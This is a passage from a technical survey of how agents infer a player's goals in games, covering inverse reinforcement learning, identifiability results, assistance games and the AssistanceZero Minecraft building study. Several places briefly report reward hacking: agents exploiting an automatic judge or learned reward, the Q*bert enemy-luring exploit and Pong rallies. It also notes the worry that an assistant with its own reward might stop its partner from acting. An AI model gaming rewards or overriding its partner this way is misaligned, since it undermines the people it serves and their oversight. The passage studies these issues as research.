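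Written criteria also seem to help, since *MCU* reports that GPT-4o judged less well without them. But they don't remove the need to know the goal, because GPT-4o writes them from a short description of the task. If a player wants windows facing the lake but hasn't said so, the criteria won't mention them.

Milani and colleagues recommend using automatic judges during development and people for the final evaluation. The final evaluation would expose an agent that had learned to exploit the automatic judge, because people would rate it low despite its high automatic score. The agents that *MCU* evaluated had learned from recordings or from a reward for diamonds, not from GPT-4o's scores. A harder test would train an agent on those scores and then check whether the experts still agreed with GPT-4o.

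## How far can a player's goal be recovered from the way they play?

People have to set aside time to judge an agent's play, but they play games anyway, and software can record every move. When the building partner in Minecraft lays a row of stone, she gives her assistant evidence about her plan without stopping to answer a question. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to use this evidence by looking for a reward function that would explain the player's behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour.

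Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied this problem for a player who always acts optimally. Even if an observer knows how the game works and what the player does in every state, many reward functions explain the play. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, because it makes every way of playing equally good.

Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward under which the player's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out a reward that is zero everywhere, but it is a convention for choosing one answer and doesn't show that the answer is right. A player who always crosses a river by the bridge may only slightly prefer it to the ferry, but the widest-margin reward would make her preference look strong.

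### One turn at a fork

Oddly, the problem gets easier if the player sometimes makes mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational player picks better actions more often, but not always. In state $s$, she takes action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the return she can expect if she takes $a$ and plays well afterwards, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ she acts at random, and at a very high $\beta$ she almost always takes the best action.

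Suppose a player at a fork wants to reach either a cave or a village, and each step costs her 1. The left path is two steps shorter to the cave, and the right path is two steps shorter to the village. With $\beta = 1$, the chance that she turns left if she wants the cave is

$$P(\text{left} \mid \text{cave}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

If she wants the village, it is 0.12. An observer who thought both goals equally likely can now apply Bayes' rule:

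$$P(\text{cave} \mid \text{left}) = \frac{0.88 \times 0.5}{0.88 \times 0.5 + 0.12 \times 0.5} = 0.88$$

A second choice of the same kind raises this to 98%, because each choice multiplies the odds by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. An observer who initially gave the cave only a 10% chance would raise that to 45% after one left turn and 86% after two.

Bayesian inverse planning infers a player's goal from their actions. For each possible goal, a program plans how somebody with that goal would act, works out how probable the observed actions would be, and updates the probability of the goal. Davidson and colleagues used the same reasoning to recognise invented goals in their physics game. Bayesian IRL applies it to whole families of reward functions. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) explains that Bayesian IRL keeps a probability for every candidate reward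 instead of committing to one.

Assuming some randomness in the player's choices also helps distinguish a goal from a zero reward. If nothing mattered to her, she would turn left half the time, so ten left turns in a row would have a probability of about 0.001, compared with 0.28 if she wants the cave.

But the observer has to estimate or assume a value for $\beta$. After one left turn, the cave is 55% likely to be the goal if $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.8% likely if $\beta = 3$. A single step by a careful player (high $\beta$) can therefore be better evidence than several steps by a player who is wandering (low $\beta$).

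### Weighing several things at once

A list of goals doesn't suit a player who trades one thing off against another, such as a short route against a safe one. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes each state by a set of features and assumes that its reward is a weighted sum of them. The reward for a whole path $\zeta$ with feature totals $f_\zeta$ is $\theta \cdot f_\zeta$, and the task is to find the weights $\theta$.

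The method starts with the average feature totals in the recordings, $\tilde f$, and looks for a probability distribution over paths that has the same averages. Many distributions do, and some of them favour particular paths for no reason in the data. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which favours no path more than the averages require. It has the form

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

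where $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This formula holds when actions have certain results, and the method uses an approximation when they don't. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely.

To find the weights, the program starts with a guess and repeatedly moves $\theta$ in the direction

$$\tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

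which is the difference between what the player did and what the current weights predict. Suppose two paths are identical except that one crosses a patch of swamp, and the player takes it on one trip in ten. With a swamp weight of zero, the model predicts that she will cross the swamp on half of her trips. The difference is $0.1 - 0.5 = -0.4$, so the program lowers the weight. It stops at about −2.2, where the model predicts one crossing in ten.

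A real map has far too many paths to list, so the program works backwards from the end, adding up the exponentiated rewards of the paths that can follow each action. These sums give the probability of each action. The program then works forwards from the start to find how often the player would visit each state, and so how much of each feature to expect.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using more than 100,000 miles of driving on a network of over 300,000 road segments. On 7,403 trips that the program hadn't trained on, the route it rated most likely shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route.

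The model can also infer where a driver is going. After she has driven from A to B, the probability of each destination is

$$P(\text{dest} \mid A \to B) \propto P(\text{dest}) \times \frac{\sum_{\zeta:\, B \to \text{dest}} e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{\sum_{\zeta:\, A \to \text{dest}} e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}$$

The fraction is large when the trip so far has brought the driver efficiently closer to that destination. In one example with five possible destinations, a taxi was heading west, so it was almost certainly not going to any of the three in the east. The route so far suited both of the others, so their relative probability depended mainly on how often drivers went to each.

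If the player's reward is a weighted sum of the features and the feature totals match, an agent that follows the model earns as much as she did, whatever her real weights are. The method is therefore good for imitation, but an agent can do as well as the player without having learned what she wants. Tucker and colleagues point out that an earlier method with the same guarantee could do arbitrarily badly once the environment worked differently, and say that maximising entropy helps.

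### Learning rewards from Atari games

Video games are a harder test because nobody supplies the features. Tucker and colleagues wrote in 2018 that reinforcement learning with a known score outperformed people in 70% of Atari games, while no IRL method had reached human level in any of the games.

Researchers adapted a method called adversarial IRL, which trains two networks against each other. One network plays the game. The other learns to distinguish that play from recordings of an expert, and gives more reward to moves that look like the expert's. As the first network improves, its play becomes harder to tell apart from the expert's. The expert was a program trained on the real score, and the researchers used eight recordings of its play.

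In Catcher, a simple game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, the best agents did about as well as the expert. In the racing game Enduro, the expert scored over 400 points, but the agents scored only a few. They had learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars.

A player's goal is hard to recover partly because the input is so large. An Atari agent typically receives 28,224 numbers at each step, compared with 376 for a simulated walking robot. Another difficulty is that experts avoid obstacles in more than one way. If the recordings show some swerves to the left and some to the right, a crude reward model may favour both about equally, and the agent may crash because it doesn't swerve far enough either way.

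IRL usually looks for a reward that makes the recorded play seem nearly optimal, so an agent trained on a clumsy player's recordings also plays clumsily. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX, which instead looks for a reward that explains why some recordings are better than others. For each of eight Atari games, they took 12 recordings from an agent at different points in its training and ranked them by the game's score. They then trained a reward model, without access to the score, to give higher total rewards to clips from higher-ranked recordings, using the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used for human comparisons.

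A ranking also rules out the zero reward, which would give every recording the same total. Because the reward model has learned what distinguishes better recordings from worse ones, an agent can keep improving past the best recording.

| Game | Best recording | Agent trained with T-REX | Agent that imitated the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 568 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 13 |
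| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 88 |

The agents beat the best recording in seven of the eight games, although Brown and colleagues report the best of three training runs. A high score doesn't prove that the reward model had found the goal. In Q\*bert, the reward model's predictions matched the real score poorly outside the recordings, and the agent earned its points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, which never happened in the recordings. In Pong, the reward model learned to give higher rewards to long games without a clear winner, much like the endless rallies in Christiano and colleagues' experiment.

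Brown and colleagues also tried recordings of novice human players, still ranked by score. T-REX beat the best of these recordings in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman. They also had online workers rank the original recordings by watching videos. Depending on the game, 63% to 88% of the workers' comparisons agreed with the score. With these rankings, T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

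All these rankings came from the score or from people who had read a description of the game's goal. An observer watching a stranger build a house usually has neither a score nor a description. The researchers found a partial substitute in three simulated walking tasks by assuming that later recordings of a learner were better than earlier ones. In most cases, this worked about as well as the true ranking. It might also work for somebody practising a jump, but not for somebody building a house, because the later blocks aren't better than the earlier ones.

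### Recognising goals in Crystal Island

Goals are harder to infer in open-world games because players wander, get distracted and plan inefficiently. Researchers often test goal recognition on Crystal Island, an educational game in which middle school students learn microbiology by solving a science mystery. All the students have the same overall objective, so researchers try to recognise which smaller goal a student is working on.

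Most of this research does not use the model of a rational player and instead learns directly from recordings in which the goals are known. Min, Mott and colleagues (2016), in *Player Goal Recognition in Open-World Digital Games with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, trained a network that processes actions in order and keeps information from earlier ones. It was significantly more accurate than previous methods. Min, Mott and colleagues (2017), in *Multimodal Goal Recognition in Open-World Digital Games*, added recordings of where 140 players were looking. With this data, the network predicted goals more accurately and recognised them earlier, perhaps because players look at things before they act on them.

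More recent research uses language models. *Language Model-Based Player Goal Recognition in Open World Digital Games*, by Kim, Goslen and colleagues, applies them to an educational game of this kind, and *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) studies models not trained on the task. Without labelled recordings, a language model has to rely on what its training text suggests people usually want.

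A network trained on labelled goals doesn't need to assume that students play well, because it can learn their typical detours. But it can only choose among the goals in its training data. It could recognise that a student is trying to test a food sample if that was one of the labels, but not that she is seeing whether she can climb onto a roof.

### Different rewards behind the same play

More recordings would help with many of these problems, but some uncertainty would always remain because the reward may include potential-based shaping, a bonus that the agent later loses. Such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, so somebody watching an agent carry an item to a goal can't tell whether it also gets one for holding the item.

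Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much remains unknown for a player much like the Boltzmann-rational one, who also allows for the randomness of her own later choices. Suppose the observer knows her policy $\pi$ perfectly, along with her discount factor $\gamma$ and the probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ of each next state. Then every reward that explains her play has the form

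$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how random her choices are and corresponds to $1/\beta$. The observer can choose any value of $v(s)$ for each state. In a game with 10 states and 4 actions, the reward has 40 numbers. The policy fixes only 30 of them, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so 10 remain free.

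The freedom exists because a player's choices reflect both the reward for an action and the value of where it leads, without separating them. Suppose a player keeps going through a red door into a library. She may like red doors, or she may want to be in the library. If a designer changes the map so that the red door leads to a cellar, her next choice will help to show which explanation is right.

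Cao and colleagues prove that observing a player in two environments is enough to determine the reward up to an added constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. Observing play for the same reward under two different discount factors can also work, since a player who cares little about the future has less reason to take an action whose reward comes only later. If the two environments are almost alike, small errors in estimating the policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward. The proof also assumes that the player wants the same things in both environments, but people's goals may change when a game changes.

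Another solution is to assume part of the answer, for instance that waiting earns nothing in any state, which supplies the 10 missing numbers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises this idea of an anchor action with a known reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the underlying problem to both econometrics and machine learning, and describes each field's standard convention for resolving it. A convention gives a single answer, but assuming that waiting earns nothing will give the wrong one if the player enjoys standing still and looking at the view.

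*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to games with continuous states and actions, such as steering a car. The reward can still be recovered only up to shaping, and it remains uncertain for anything the player never does. For example, if nobody can enter a tower on a map, recordings from that map contain no evidence about what the player would do with the treasure inside.

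Much of this uncertainty is harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that combining shaping with multiplication by a positive number has a simple effect on the return $G$. For all play that starts in the same state, it gives

$$G_2 = c\,G_1 + d, \qquad c > 0$$

The two rewards therefore produce the same ranking of all courses of play, and of gambles over them. An assistant working in the same map can use either reward.

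Whether an ambiguity about the player's goal matters depends on how the assistant will use its estimate. If the assistant has assigned the library's value to the red door itself, then in a new map it will hold that door open even when the door leads to the cellar. The shaping bonus was harmless only as long as it depended on where the door actually led.

### Does she want the cave, or choose badly?

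So far the observer has known how the player turns her goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without this knowledge. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which includes all her skill, habits and biases and turns the reward into a policy:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer sees only the player's policy $\pi$, and for any reward, some planner produces exactly the observed play. At the fork, for example, these three explanations predict the same play.

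| What the player wants | How she chooses | Chance of turning left |
|---|---|---|
| The cave | Usually takes the better path ($\beta = 1$) | 88% |
| The village | Usually takes the worse path ($\beta = -1$) | 88% |
| Nothing in particular | Turns left 88% of the time out of habit | 88% |

With $\beta = -1$, the conclusion is reversed, and after a left turn the village is 88% likely to be the goal. Watching the player at more forks doesn't help, because a village-seeker who chooses badly makes the same choices as a cave-seeker who chooses well. The same problem arises in every environment, since putting one minus sign in front of the reward and another in the planner leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

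Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens the program, so a reward and its opposite are about equally simple. Explaining the play as habit may be simpler than the true explanation, because it needs only a description of what the player does.

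A realistic explanation has to describe the player's biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include such differences. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of their argument as a conjecture and support it qualitatively. Their argument about minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture, but it does assume a programming language in which negation is short to write.

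People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and suggest building a small set of them into inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

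One such assumption, that $\beta$ is positive, is enough to rule out the second row of the table. It is hard to dispute in most games, because people rarely play to lose. The result is therefore less of a concern for telling a goal from its opposite than for dealing with people's systematic mistakes.

### Mistakes that repeat themselves

Suppose the player at the fork wants the village but wrongly thinks the right-hand path is blocked, so she turns left every time. An observer who treats her mistakes as random slips becomes more certain with each turn that she wants the cave, and after ten turns would put the odds at nearly 500 million to one. More data makes the conclusion worse because the observer's model doesn't allow for false beliefs.

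A wrong model of patience can also reverse what somebody seems to want. Suppose a player values bread at 1 and a diamond at 2. She can reach the bread in one step or the diamond in ten. With a discount factor of 0.9, the diamond is worth only $0.9^9 \times 2 \approx 0.77$ to her at the start, so she takes the bread slightly more often. An observer who knows that bread is worth 1 but assumes a discount factor of 0.99 will calculate the diamond's value as

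$$\frac{0.77}{0.99^9} \approx 0.85$$

and conclude that she prefers bread. The observer's model predicts her choices here perfectly, so these recordings can't expose the error. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* puts the general point, a reward inferred with the wrong model of behaviour may be well defined but still differ from the player's real one.

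Some errors in the model are less serious. If the observer assumes $\beta = 1$ for a player whose $\beta$ is 2, and has no fixed scale for the reward, every estimated reward is twice its true value, but the order of the player's preferences is unchanged.

Testing the model in a second situation would catch the error about patience. When the bread and the diamond are both one step away, the player chooses the diamond about 73% of the time, while the observer's model predicts 46%. The observer can then look for a discount factor that fits both situations. A second map can help check the model of the player as well as narrow down her reward.

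Researchers can also build known biases into the model. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with specific weaknesses such as short-sighted planning. One of these weaknesses is discounting that makes people change their minds as a reward gets closer. For example, a player who plans to save her food may eat it once she is holding it.

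*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies what an observer can learn about players whose preferences change over time because of how they discount future rewards. Naive players don't foresee the change, while sophisticated ones plan around it. The paper proves that in games that always end within a fixed number of steps, the play of a sophisticated, Boltzmann-rational player determines her reward up to a modified form of shaping. An observer that knows the bias therefore faces much the same kind of uncertainty as with an ordinary player. But the modified shaping differs from ordinary shaping, so the observer needs to know which kind of player it is watching.

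False beliefs, such as the one about the blocked path, are harder to list in advance. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) starts from the premise that an observer may be unable to tell what an agent believes about the world. It examines which actions the agent might take in a new situation, given every set of beliefs that fits its past behaviour. If every set leads to the same action, the observer can predict that action without knowing which beliefs the agent holds. For example, the player will probably turn left tomorrow whether she wants the cave or wrongly thinks the other path is blocked, but the difference matters once somebody tells her that the path is open.

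### An unbroken vase as evidence

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) start from the idea that a place where people have been acting already reflects what they want, so the way people play isn't the only evidence of their goals. In their example, a robot has to cross a room to a purple door, and Alice, who uses the room, has forgotten to tell it not to break the vase in the middle. The vase is still whole after Alice has been walking around it, so the robot can infer that she cares about it.

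The method is a version of maximum-entropy IRL for an observer who sees only the final state $s_0$. It adds up the probabilities of every past that could have led there:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

It then looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the observed state most probable. Suppose Alice can cross the room by two equally short routes, one of which goes through the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, it has a 0.5 probability of surviving each trip. If she does, it always survives. Assuming both possibilities are equally likely beforehand, the probability that she cares is 67% if the vase is intact after one trip and 97% if it is intact after five.

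Shah and colleagues compared their method with simpler rules that penalise a robot for changing things. When they added a toy train that moved around a track, a robot that tried to keep everything as it was immediately broke the train to keep it in the same place. Their method inferred that the train's position didn't matter but that the train should stay intact.

The robot can also infer a task from the state of a room. When it found apples in a basket near some trees, it inferred that Alice wanted apples picked and continued picking them. In another room, one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running. This evidence fit two explanations, that Alice wanted the train to run or that she disliked batteries, and the robot inferred both. The mistake did no harm there, because both inferences led it to put the remaining battery in the train.

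The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the robot could not infer her preference from the intact vase, and broke it. This happened only when the robot knew where Alice had started. If, as far as the robot knew, she could have started anywhere, some of her possible routes would have passed the vase, and finding it intact would again be evidence that she cared about it.

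The same reasoning applies to a village in Minecraft. On a server where people have played for months, undamaged farms suggest that players avoid trampling them. In a newly generated world, intact farms are no evidence of this, because nobody has played there yet. An agent can learn from the state of a place only if it knows how that state came about. Shah and colleagues gave their robot this knowledge, along with a hand-written list of features, in small grid worlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced both with learned models and reproduced skills of simulated robots, each from a single state.

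*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats all such evidence as choices that somebody with a hidden reward made from a set of options. An observer can then combine turning left, ranking two recordings and walking around a carpet into one estimate of the reward, using one kind of evidence to fill the gaps in another. For example, if the player at the fork later says that she is looking for the village, her left turns start to look like a mistake about the path.

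Each kind of evidence still needs its own account of how people choose. For example, studies have found that people reward a robot according to how well it does compared with what they expected. A clumsy assistant that finally lays a straight wall may therefore get more praise than a skilled one that builds a better wall. An observer who took the praise literally would conclude that the person giving it preferred the worse wall.

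## Can an assistant infer its partner's goal while they play?

An observer can infer a player's goal only from the moves she happens to make. An assistant that plays alongside her can also place a block and see whether she leaves it there, and she can choose some moves partly to show it what she wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this interaction as itself a game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game.

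The game begins with a draw of a goal $\theta$ from a probability distribution that both players know, but only the person sees the result. At each step, the person takes an action $a^H_t$ and the assistant takes an action $a^R_t$. Both try to maximise the same quantity,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

The assistant sees the game state and the person's actions, but not $\theta$, so it has to infer from those actions what earns reward.

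Ordinary IRL, where a program watches first and acts later, has two problems. A robot that watches a woman make coffee every morning might infer a reward for having coffee and adopt it as its own, when it should be getting coffee for her. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximize her reward. The other problem is that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach. A good teacher would also show the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what a button does or make a bad cup under supervision. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) already described an assistant helping a person with a hidden goal, but it treated the person as part of the environment, so she had no reason to teach.

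### When a worse move teaches more

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show with a small example that playing as well as possible can be the wrong way to demonstrate a goal. In the example, a person values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1 - \theta$. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so she likes staples very slightly better. If she makes two staples, she earns 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she earns only 1, but the robot concludes that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's turn.

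Two staples yield a total of $92(1 - \theta)$, and one of each yields 51. One of each is therefore better whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A person who ignored the robot would choose one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5.

The researchers also tested this in a simulated grid with several rewarding areas. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A teaching demonstrator visited the other good area as well. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots that learned from the teaching demonstrations did better on every measure. But the demonstrators were programs, and the teaching program knew how the robot would interpret its path.

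The best pair of strategies in an assistance game assumes that the partners have agreed on how to interpret each other. Real partners have no such agreement, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this coordination problem for later work. Agents had the same difficulty with hints in Hanabi. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the assistant should conclude from one move depends on the person's whole strategy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

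Finding the best strategies is also computationally hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the work by proving that the assistant needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about $\theta$. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced it by a further exponential factor and removed the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs who play the same kind of game many times. Its algorithms approach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the reward that the best joint strategy would earn, and the paper proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

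### Building a house from somebody else's plan

For years, researchers tested assistance games in small grid worlds with about ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to a simplified Minecraft building site, an 11 × 10 × 10 grid in which each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. A person can see the house she is supposed to build, but the assistant can't. The houses come from an earlier collection of Minecraft buildings made by people, and Laidlaw and colleagues estimate that there are over $10^{400}$ possible goals.

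The reward is the change in edit distance $d$, the smallest number of blocks that somebody would have to place or break to turn the current site $s$ into the finished house $\theta$:

$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

Here $s'$ is the site after both players have acted. (The paper prints the two distances in the opposite order, but also gives +1 for a correct action, which requires this order.) A correct block earns +1 and a mistaken one costs 1, so a block that is right with probability $p$ earns on average

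$$p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

An assistant that is right 30% of the time loses 0.4 points per block on average, while one that stands still loses nothing. Building raises the expected score only when $p$ is above one half. The actual scoring is slightly more lenient, because a block of the wrong type scores 0 if some block belongs in that place. Still, an untrained assistant has thousands of possible actions and doesn't know what the house should look like, so it does best by not touching anything.

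Waiting can also be sensible. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure that a ten-block wall belongs in an empty spot. Building it at once earns $10 \times 0.2 = 2$ points on average. If the assistant waits until its partner's next moves settle the question, and builds only if the wall belongs there, it averages $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ points, minus a little for the delay. It can also place one block as a test. If the wall is wrong, the partner can break that block and restore the lost point, so the average is again 6, but she has to use one of her actions to do it. It is difficult to train an assistant to wait for evidence without also teaching it never to build.

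Laidlaw and colleagues used PPO, one of the reinforcement learning methods that Hafner tried in Crafter, to train an assistant with a simulated person. The assistant learned never to build and contributed nothing. A PPO agent that could see the plan finished 99% of a house in ten minutes, so lack of building skill wasn't the cause. But without the plan, even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point, and the shared reward also rises and falls with the partner's moves. The clearest pattern in this noisy reward is that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points.

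Laidlaw and colleagues tried to make PPO work by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and by adding a training signal for choosing the right block type. These changes helped a little. But an assistant with its own reward is no longer playing an assistance game, and the researchers warn that it might gain by stopping its partner from acting so that it can do the work itself.

### Separating the guess from the move

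The paper's method, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the house separately from learning how to act. It extends AlphaZero, whose search depends on having the game's rules and result. In the building game, the assistant isn't told what its partner will do next or which blocks are correct, so the network has to estimate both.

The network takes the record of play so far, $h$, and produces four outputs. The first two, as in AlphaZero, are a probability for each action the assistant might take and an estimate of the reward still to come. The third is the probability of each block type at every place in the grid of the finished house, and the fourth is a prediction of the partner's next action.

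The search uses them together. It picks a promising action for the assistant, draws a likely action for the partner from the network's prediction, and works out how the site would look afterwards. It then estimates the reward by averaging over possible houses:

$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_\theta \hat p(\theta \mid h')\, R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

Here $h'$ is the record with the two imagined actions added. If the network gives a place a 70% chance of being stone and a 30% chance of being empty, putting stone there counts for 0.4 points. The search continues from the imagined site and predicts the house again after each imagined move, so it can account for what the partner's next moves would reveal.

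During training, the software has access to the real house, so it can correct the network's prediction at every position in the grid, whether or not the assistant built anything. KataGo benefits similarly from learning to predict which player will end up owning each point on a Go board. Another term in the training objective discourages the network from changing its predictions too abruptly, because it otherwise tends to predict whichever houses it was trained on last.

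In 1,000 test games with houses the assistants had never seen, the results were as follows.

| Assistant | House completed by both | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero performed just as well with search turned off after training, so its lead doesn't come from extra computing during the game. Memory mattered a great deal. In a smaller test, a version whose network kept no memory of earlier steps had a share of −0.6%, meaning it did slightly more damage than good.

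### What kind of person should the assistant practise with?

This test used the same simulated person the assistant had trained with, but a real partner may behave quite differently. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore built eight simulated people and compared them with recordings of five real people building houses. The recordings covered 18 sessions, half of them with a human helper. The table shows four of the eight simulated people.

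| Builder | Prediction error | House built after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The prediction error is the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log$ of the probability the model gave to what a person building alone did. With natural logarithms, an error of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15%, and 12.23 to about one in 200,000.

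The PPO and AlphaZero builders learned to finish the house for reward. They build much faster than people do and assign almost no probability to many actions people take. The PPO builder approximates the Boltzmann-rational player that IRL often assumes, so that assumption fits these five people badly. These builders also rarely hesitate or waste a step, so an assistant that plays with them gets little practice at inferring the goals of people who do.

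The imitation model predicts single actions best but builds too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the slowness to accumulating errors. One odd move leaves the site in a state that no recording covers, which makes the next prediction worse. With only 18 recordings, this must happen often.

The piKL model adds search to the imitation model, as it did in board games. It predicts people almost as well as pure imitation does and builds nearly as fast as people do. The researchers trained an assistant with each of the eight simulated people, then tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the piKL partners generally did best, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero partners did worst.

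Laidlaw and colleagues then compared their method, AssistanceZero, with training the assistant by imitation. The imitation-trained assistant first learned to predict a builder's moves from 10,000 simulated games with the plan removed, and then learned from the recordings of the human helper. With the piKL builder as its partner, it placed 2.9% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 241. AssistanceZero placed 26.0% and reduced them to 179. The imitation-trained assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to copy, so more recordings might have narrowed the gap.

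### Sixteen people and a blueprint

Sixteen new participants each built the same house five times. After a practice build, they worked alone, with each of the two trained assistants, and with an experienced Minecraft player, in varying order. None of the helpers could see the house plan, and participants didn't know which helper they had. On average, they rated helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 for AssistanceZero, 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant, and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

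Participants were impressed by how the assistant took corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the rest. It also dug out a foundation after watching somebody mark the outline. Although nobody had programmed either response, both follow from the assistant's prediction of the house, which changes with each thing its partner does.

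This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a detailed goal during play, but the goal was unusually convenient. Participants saw it as a transparent blueprint over the site, so they knew every block in advance and had no reason to change their minds. Somebody who wants windows facing the lake but hasn't thought about the roof would be harder to help. Edit distance also counts every block equally, even though a block that seals the front door matters more than one missing from a back wall.

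The human models are based on only five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. The test houses were new but came from the same collection as the training houses, so the results don't show how well the assistant would perform on a bridge or a statue.

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an assistant on people's judgements. Unlike the robot hand that hovered in front of the camera, an assistant rewarded for the actual house has nothing to gain from merely looking helpful. But Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test a full RLHF assistant. They argue that RLHF suits one agent better than a pair, and that people can't easily say whether a single step left was better than a step up. Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips instead of single actions, so some version of the test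 seems possible.

The protection against an assistant that only looks helpful also depends on the software having access to the real goal during training, which it has for a blueprint but wouldn't have for a scenic waterfall.

### Combining what people do with what they say

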